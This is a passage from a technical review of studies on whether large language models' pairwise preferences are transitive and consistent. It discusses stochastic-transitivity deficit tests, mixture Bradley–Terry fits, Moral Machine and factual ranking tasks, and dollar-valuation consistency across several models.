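1. Compute each item's average win probability against the other 49 items, and sort the items by it.
2. Take all 19,600 sets of three items in that order, A, B and C, and compute the mean deficit introduced in the background section: the average of max{P(A over B), P(B over C)} − P(A over C), with negative values set to zero.
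3. Fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win probabilities into a choice probability. The curve equals 0.5 at a gap of zero and never falls as the gap grows, but can otherwise take any shape.
4. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of votes per pair, and compute the mean deficit of each.
5. Count how many simulated deficits are at least as large as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

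GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, had intransitive preferences on one triple in the Moral Machine task. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. If the three probabilities were 0.6 for the athlete over the executive, 0.7 for the executive over the woman, and 0.2 for the athlete over the woman, the deficit would be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

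Suppose the average win probabilities were 0.60 for the athlete, 0.55 for the executive and 0.45 for the woman. The gaps are 0.05 between the athlete and the executive, 0.10 between the executive and the woman, and 0.15 between the athlete and the woman. Because the curve never falls as the gap widens, it gives the athlete at least as high a probability of beating the woman as it gives the favorite in either other pair. Any deficit in the simulated votes for this triple is therefore due to chance.

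The published formula omits the condition that strong transitivity applies only when A beats B and B beats C each at least half the time. If P(A over B) is 0.4, P(B over C) is 0.7 and P(A over C) is 0.65, the probabilities satisfy strong transitivity with the items in the order B, A, C, but the formula gives a deficit of 0.05. It can also miss real violations. The simulations use the same formula, so the comparison with chance is still informative, but the mean deficit is not an exact measure of violations.

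### Deficits within a single prompt and order

Pooling votes from different prompts could create violations even if the model had one ordering for each prompt. To check this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately in each of the eight conditions. The table shows the median excess, which is the real deficit minus the average simulated deficit. The paper gives no result for Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives.

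| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0115 | 0.0259 | 0.0167 | 0.0192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.0240 | 0.0776 | 0.0168 | 0.0214 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0113 | 0.0329 | 0.0112 | 0.0308 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0275 | 0.0864 | 0.0241 | 0.0414 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0577 | 0.0924 | 0.0633 | 0.0771 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0379 | 0.0393 | 0.0303 | 0.0551 |
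| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0172 | 0.0859 | 0.0002 | – |

The largest excess was for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, where the average triple fell short by about 9 percentage points more than the simulations predict. The smallest was 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The excess was positive in every condition. The main text gives p < 0.01 for all the controlled tests, while the results table gives p ≤ 0.05 for all of them and 0.001 for most. Both statements cover the excess of only 0.0002, so statistical significance is a poor guide to size here. With enough votes, a test like this will detect departures too small to matter.

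The factual tasks are a useful comparison because cities and isotopes have a true order. Five of the six models with results for both jokes and half-lives had a larger excess on half-lives. Violations of this size can therefore come from mistakes about facts, without any conflict of values.

Option labels could also cause violations of strong transitivity, and these controls do not remove that possibility. The models saw each item labelled with a random letter. As written, the study's algorithm draws two letters for each pair and keeps them through every prompt and both orders. If a pair is labelled A and Q and the model favours the letter A, its votes all shift toward the same item, and collecting more votes will not cancel the shift. Different pairs would get different shifts, which could break strong transitivity even if the model had a single score for each item. Chawla and colleagues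 describe a check for label effects but did not run it.

The results also don't include a rate of preference cycles. The appendix describes an equivalent measure for weak stochastic transitivity, but the table covers only the strong form and a quantity labelled MST. This quantity measures how far the probabilities depart from the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply, not moderate stochastic transitivity.

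### What the results rule out

The test rejects a model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed errors. But strong transitivity can also fail with one score per item if the errors are larger for some items than for others. The test therefore doesn't support the broader claim by Chawla and colleagues that no single utility can explain the results, "however noisy" it is.

Chawla and colleagues give Denver as an example. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations violated strong transitivity in 13.8% of triples that included Denver, compared with 5.7% on average. (An appendix gives a violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Denver is the 19th largest US city. When they fitted several orderings to the model's answers, Denver came third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering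 with the most weight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model ranks Denver third in 41% of answers and 41st in the other 59%. Suppose also that it usually ranks two other cities 10th and 20th, and picks the 10th over the 20th in 95% of answers. Each of these cities beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the 10th city to beat Denver at least 95% of the time, so the deficit is 0.36. Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds, and the preferences do not form a cycle.

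A single ordering with unequal errors gives almost the same result. Suppose the three cities have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with Denver last. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the first two cities and 3 for Denver, because the model is very uncertain about it. The first city then beats the second 96% of the time, the second beats Denver 57%, and the first beats Denver 63%, so uncertainty about one city is enough to violate strong transitivity.

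*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a model of this kind, with a separate average score and error size for each item. The model therefore does not assume identically distributed errors, and the test by Chawla and colleagues does not reject it, although they list it among the models that make this assumption.

Random utility models in general can even violate weak transitivity if their errors are correlated in the right way. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example in which A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, but A beats C with probability 0.4.

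Noise is also hard to distinguish from a mixture of orderings. A random utility model, such as Bradley–Terry, draws a score for every item, and each set of scores puts the items in some order, so the model is itself a mixture of orderings. The deficit test rejects the mixtures that come from independent, identically distributed errors, but it can't show whether the remaining variation comes from distinct sets of values or from uncertainty about individual items.

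### The approximation behind the simulations

The simulations adapt work by Singh and Davidov. Under a one-score model, the choice probability depends on the gap between two items' scores. As an approximation, Chawla and colleagues assume that it depends on the gap between the items' average win probabilities, which they use instead of estimating the scores.

Expected average win probabilities always put items in the same order as their scores, but the gaps between them can be misleading because win probabilities are squeezed together near 0 and 1. For example, if a Bradley–Terry judge gives A a score of 5, B a score of 4, and 48 other items scores very close to 0, the average win probabilities of A and B are 0.988 and 0.967. That gap is only 0.02, yet A beats B 73% of the time. Two items in the middle with the same gap would have nearly equal scores, and one would beat the other only 52%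 of the time, so a single curve can't convert gaps into win probabilities correctly for both pairs.

Chawla and colleagues note that the approximation is good when all the scores are close together. But their fitted scores for Denver alone span about 25 units across orderings, on a scale where a lead of 1.1 gives a 75% chance of winning.

A poor fit doesn't directly create false violations, since a true one-score judge and the fitted curve both satisfy strong transitivity, but it changes how much chance variation the simulations predict. This matters most when there are few votes. If all 50 items were equally good, sampling error alone would produce a mean deficit of about 0.04 with 100 votes per pair and about 0.13 with ten. Without knowing the number of votes per condition, it is hard to say how much of an excess of 0.02 could come from the approximation.

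### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a "parliament of thoughts", whose members each have a consistent ranking. To test this, they fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model with up to five orderings. For each comparison, the mixture model first picks ordering k with probability π_k. It then flips a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's own scores, θ. Overall,

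P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk))]

The coin flip represents cases where the language model has no real preference and says it is choosing at random.

To summarise how many orderings a fit uses, they compute an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k)

One ordering with all the weight gives 1, and five with equal weights give 5. Two orderings weighted 90% and 10% give about 1.4, because the second is rarely used.

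| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

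The asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly. DeepSeek-R1 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 on city populations come close to the maximum of five orderings, so they might use more if the statistical model allowed it. In tests on artificial data, the method also recovered the orderings less accurately when there were five.

In eight of the 28 cases, the effective number is 1.00, meaning the fitted mixture is a single ordering with coin flips. Such a mixture always satisfies strong transitivity, because the formula above then rises steadily with the score gap. Yet the deficit test found violations in all eight cases. OLMo 3's excess on half-lives was 0.0771, the fifth largest in the study, and the fitted mixture explains none of it. Something other than a few distinct orderings must cause the violations there, such as label effects or errors specific to certain pairs.

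To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four, and predicted the votes in the fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as both an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with coin flips added. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

The better predictions show that the extra orderings capture a real pattern in the answers. But Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with two statistical models that had a single ordering and identically distributed errors. They did not test one with a different error size for each item, or one that allows cycles, so the better predictions are not specific evidence for a mixture. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate a mixture from errors correlated across items. They also say that the orderings need independent confirmation, for example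 from the language models' written reasoning or internal activations, and that a more flexible formula could account for influences such as prompt order.

The orderings may also come from differences between the prompts. The deficit test used votes from one condition at a time, but the mixture appears to have used votes pooled over all eight. On the jokes task, for example, half of the prompts told the model it was a professional comedian. If a model had one ranking as a comedian and another without the role, the fit would produce two orderings even though the model had only one for any given prompt.

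### Three orderings in human Moral Machine votes

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes on the same 50 Moral Machine characters. It divided the votes into three orderings:

- 59% of the weight went to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals;
- 26% went to one that protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women;
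- 15% went to a third with no clear interpretation.

The effective number of orderings is about 2.6. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on this task, which resembles the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68). The smaller and older Gemma 3 12B has two orderings, and neither matches the main human ones.

These weights are shares of comparisons, and the fit does not use the voters' identities, so it cannot show whether 59% of people hold the first view or many people switch between the first and second. Disagreement between people is the obvious explanation, but a single language model has no direct counterpart to it. Chawla and colleagues argue that models learn conflicting views from the many people who wrote their training text. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but it doesn't explain why Qwen 2.5 14B has a higher effective number for isotope half-lives than for moral choices.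 For factual tasks, they attribute the orderings to persistent confusion about particular items.

### Why a good fit does not rule out cyclic preferences

A mixture of orderings can fit much better than Bradley–Terry even when the judge's preferences are actually cyclic and match none of those orderings. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each. The Bradley–Terry model with the lowest squared error predicts 50% for every pair, which gives an error of 0.16 per pair. A mixture of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB in equal shares predicts 67% for each of the judge's preferred choices, which reduces the error to 0.054.

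The triangle inequality, which Regenwetter and colleagues used for gambles, could detect this, because the judge's three probabilities around the loop add up to 2.7 and the sum for a mixture is at most 2. The invented figures for the athlete, the executive and the old woman (0.6, 0.7 and 0.8) add up to 2.1, which is also too high for a mixture. The Denver example passes this test because its violation of strong transitivity involves no cycle.

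Chawla and colleagues have the votes needed for this test but do not report it. With 19,600 triples, some sums would exceed 2 by chance, so an analyst would need to compare them with sums from data simulated under the best-fitting mixture. The analyst should also work within one prompt and redraw the letters for every vote. As with the gambles, passing the test would not prove that a mixture is correct, and failing it would not prove that preferences are cyclic.

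### Direct tests of a mixture

Wasson and colleagues ran a complete test of this kind on moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short scenarios that violated different moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, and asked which was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of choice probabilities, or 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities from the model's first output token, so there was no sampling error. For each set, they then checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible orderings of the principles could produce it.

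Only 13 of the 60 sets of seven fitted a mixture. The majority choices matched a single ordering in 36 sets, and the other 24 (40%) contained at least one majority cycle. At least 11 of those 24 also failed the mixture test, because only 13 sets passed it overall.

This is weaker evidence against a parliament than it looks, because the mixture test is very strict when the probabilities are exact. As with the gambles, choices that follow a clear ranking can fail it. For example, probabilities of 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.95 for A over C break the triangle inequality. This happened with GPT-5.2. In six of its 12 sets, every pair followed one ordering with a probability of at least 0.9, but only five of the 12 fitted a mixture, so at least one clearly ranked set failed the test.

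Position bias likely caused many of the cycles, because each set used a single presentation order. Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles, or the cycles found, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture test. Only Llama 4 still had cycles, in 11 of its 35 triples, whereas coin flips would produce an average of 8.75.

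Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact because, for three of the four models, the ranking matched none of that model's individual sets. They also point out that the average of several mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can make choices fit a mixture but can never stop them from fitting one. This is a good reason to distrust a mixture fitted to votes from several prompts. However, they averaged over severity levels and presentation orders together. Part of the improvement may be legitimate, because averaging over the two orders cancels position bias, as it did on AlpacaEval.

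Earlier results for gambles were much more favourable to mixtures. In a 2025 study, Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles, three of them based on Tversky's. They described the gambles in six formats, such as percentages or fractions, and collected 20 answers per pair. They tested each condition 300 times and found substantial evidence against a mixture in ten tests and against weak transitivity in one. Seven of these 11 failures came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from models without chat or instruction training.

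That last result may not mean that untrained models have more coherent preferences. Half of the 20 answers came from each presentation order, so a model that always chose the gamble presented first would split evenly on every pair, and even splits satisfy both conditions. A model must have fairly firm preferences before it can violate either condition.

### Cycle rates and model capability

Mazeika and colleagues give the best-known evidence that cycles become rarer as models improve. They asked 18 open-weight and five proprietary models to choose between possible states of the world from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both presentation orders.

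They then sampled triples and estimated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The appendix cited for the sampling method does not describe it, so it is unclear whether they counted cycles among single votes or among majority choices.

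The cycle rate could have fallen without the underlying preferences becoming more coherent. The same study found that more capable models chose more decisively, and decisive judges produce fewer cycles by chance. With one vote per pair, a Bradley–Terry judge who picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.95 each produces cycles in only 0.5% of such triples. Mazeika and colleagues do not compare their rates with what each model's decisiveness would predict. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, is better designed for this purpose because it compares the observed share of cycles with the shares from coin flips and from votes simulated using each model's own Bradley–Terry scores.

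Rates below 1% are compatible with the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, because strong transitivity can fail without a cycle, as in the Denver example. The items also differ in difficulty, since a kayak and an asteroid strike are much easier to rank than two mediocre jokes.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that even the best models sometimes chose the same label when the order of the two options was swapped. GPT-4o tended to choose "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Their reason is that averaging the two orders made the fitted scores predict other choices better. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models had a position or label bias that affected close comparisons most.

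### Consistency of dollar amounts

Asking models for amounts is a stricter test than asking them for choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked them to value flights, apartments and hotel rooms in dollars. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others named two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer is better and could cost more. The models answered each question 15 times.

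The first test compares a model's direct answer about two options with the sum of its answers for two steps through a third option. Suppose a model's answers put offer B $40 above A, and C $30 above B. C should then be $70 above A. If the direct answer is $50, the amounts are inconsistent, although the ranking C, B, A contains no cycle.

The second test compares the answers to the two kinds of question. Suppose a model values a flight priced at $350 at $400, and another priced at $380 at $450. The first is then worth $50 more than it costs and the second $70 more, so a direct comparison should favour the second by $20.

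The table shows how often the two estimates differed significantly, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Direct answer and two steps differ | Opposite offers | Two kinds of question differ | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
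| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The second column sets an upper limit on the rate of clear cycles, though none of these figures measures that rate directly. If a model clearly preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, the sum of the two steps would favour C while the direct answer favoured A. The column therefore includes every clear cycle, along with cases that are not cycles. At most four of the 96 two-step comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 could be clear cycles, and three of the models had none. Clear cycles are rare or absent in these data, although inconsistent amounts are common.

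For every model, the favoured offer differed between the two kinds of question more often than between the direct and two-step answers. This inconsistency comes from the procedure, and repeating each question would not remove it.

Qwen's low rates do not show that it is the most consistent model. Ford and colleagues calculated the single set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. For hotels, Qwen's answers differed from these values by 44.9% of the typical price, the worst result of the six. Its rates were probably low because its answers varied so much between calls that 15 calls were too few to establish many differences.

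A small additional test split each of four gradual changes into 2, 8 or 16 steps. For every model, the sum of the answers for 8 or 16 steps was further from the direct answer, on average, than the sum for two steps. This resembles Tversky's idea that people ignore small differences but notice large ones. It could also happen if the models rounded each answer to a convenient number, because the rounding errors could add up over many small steps.
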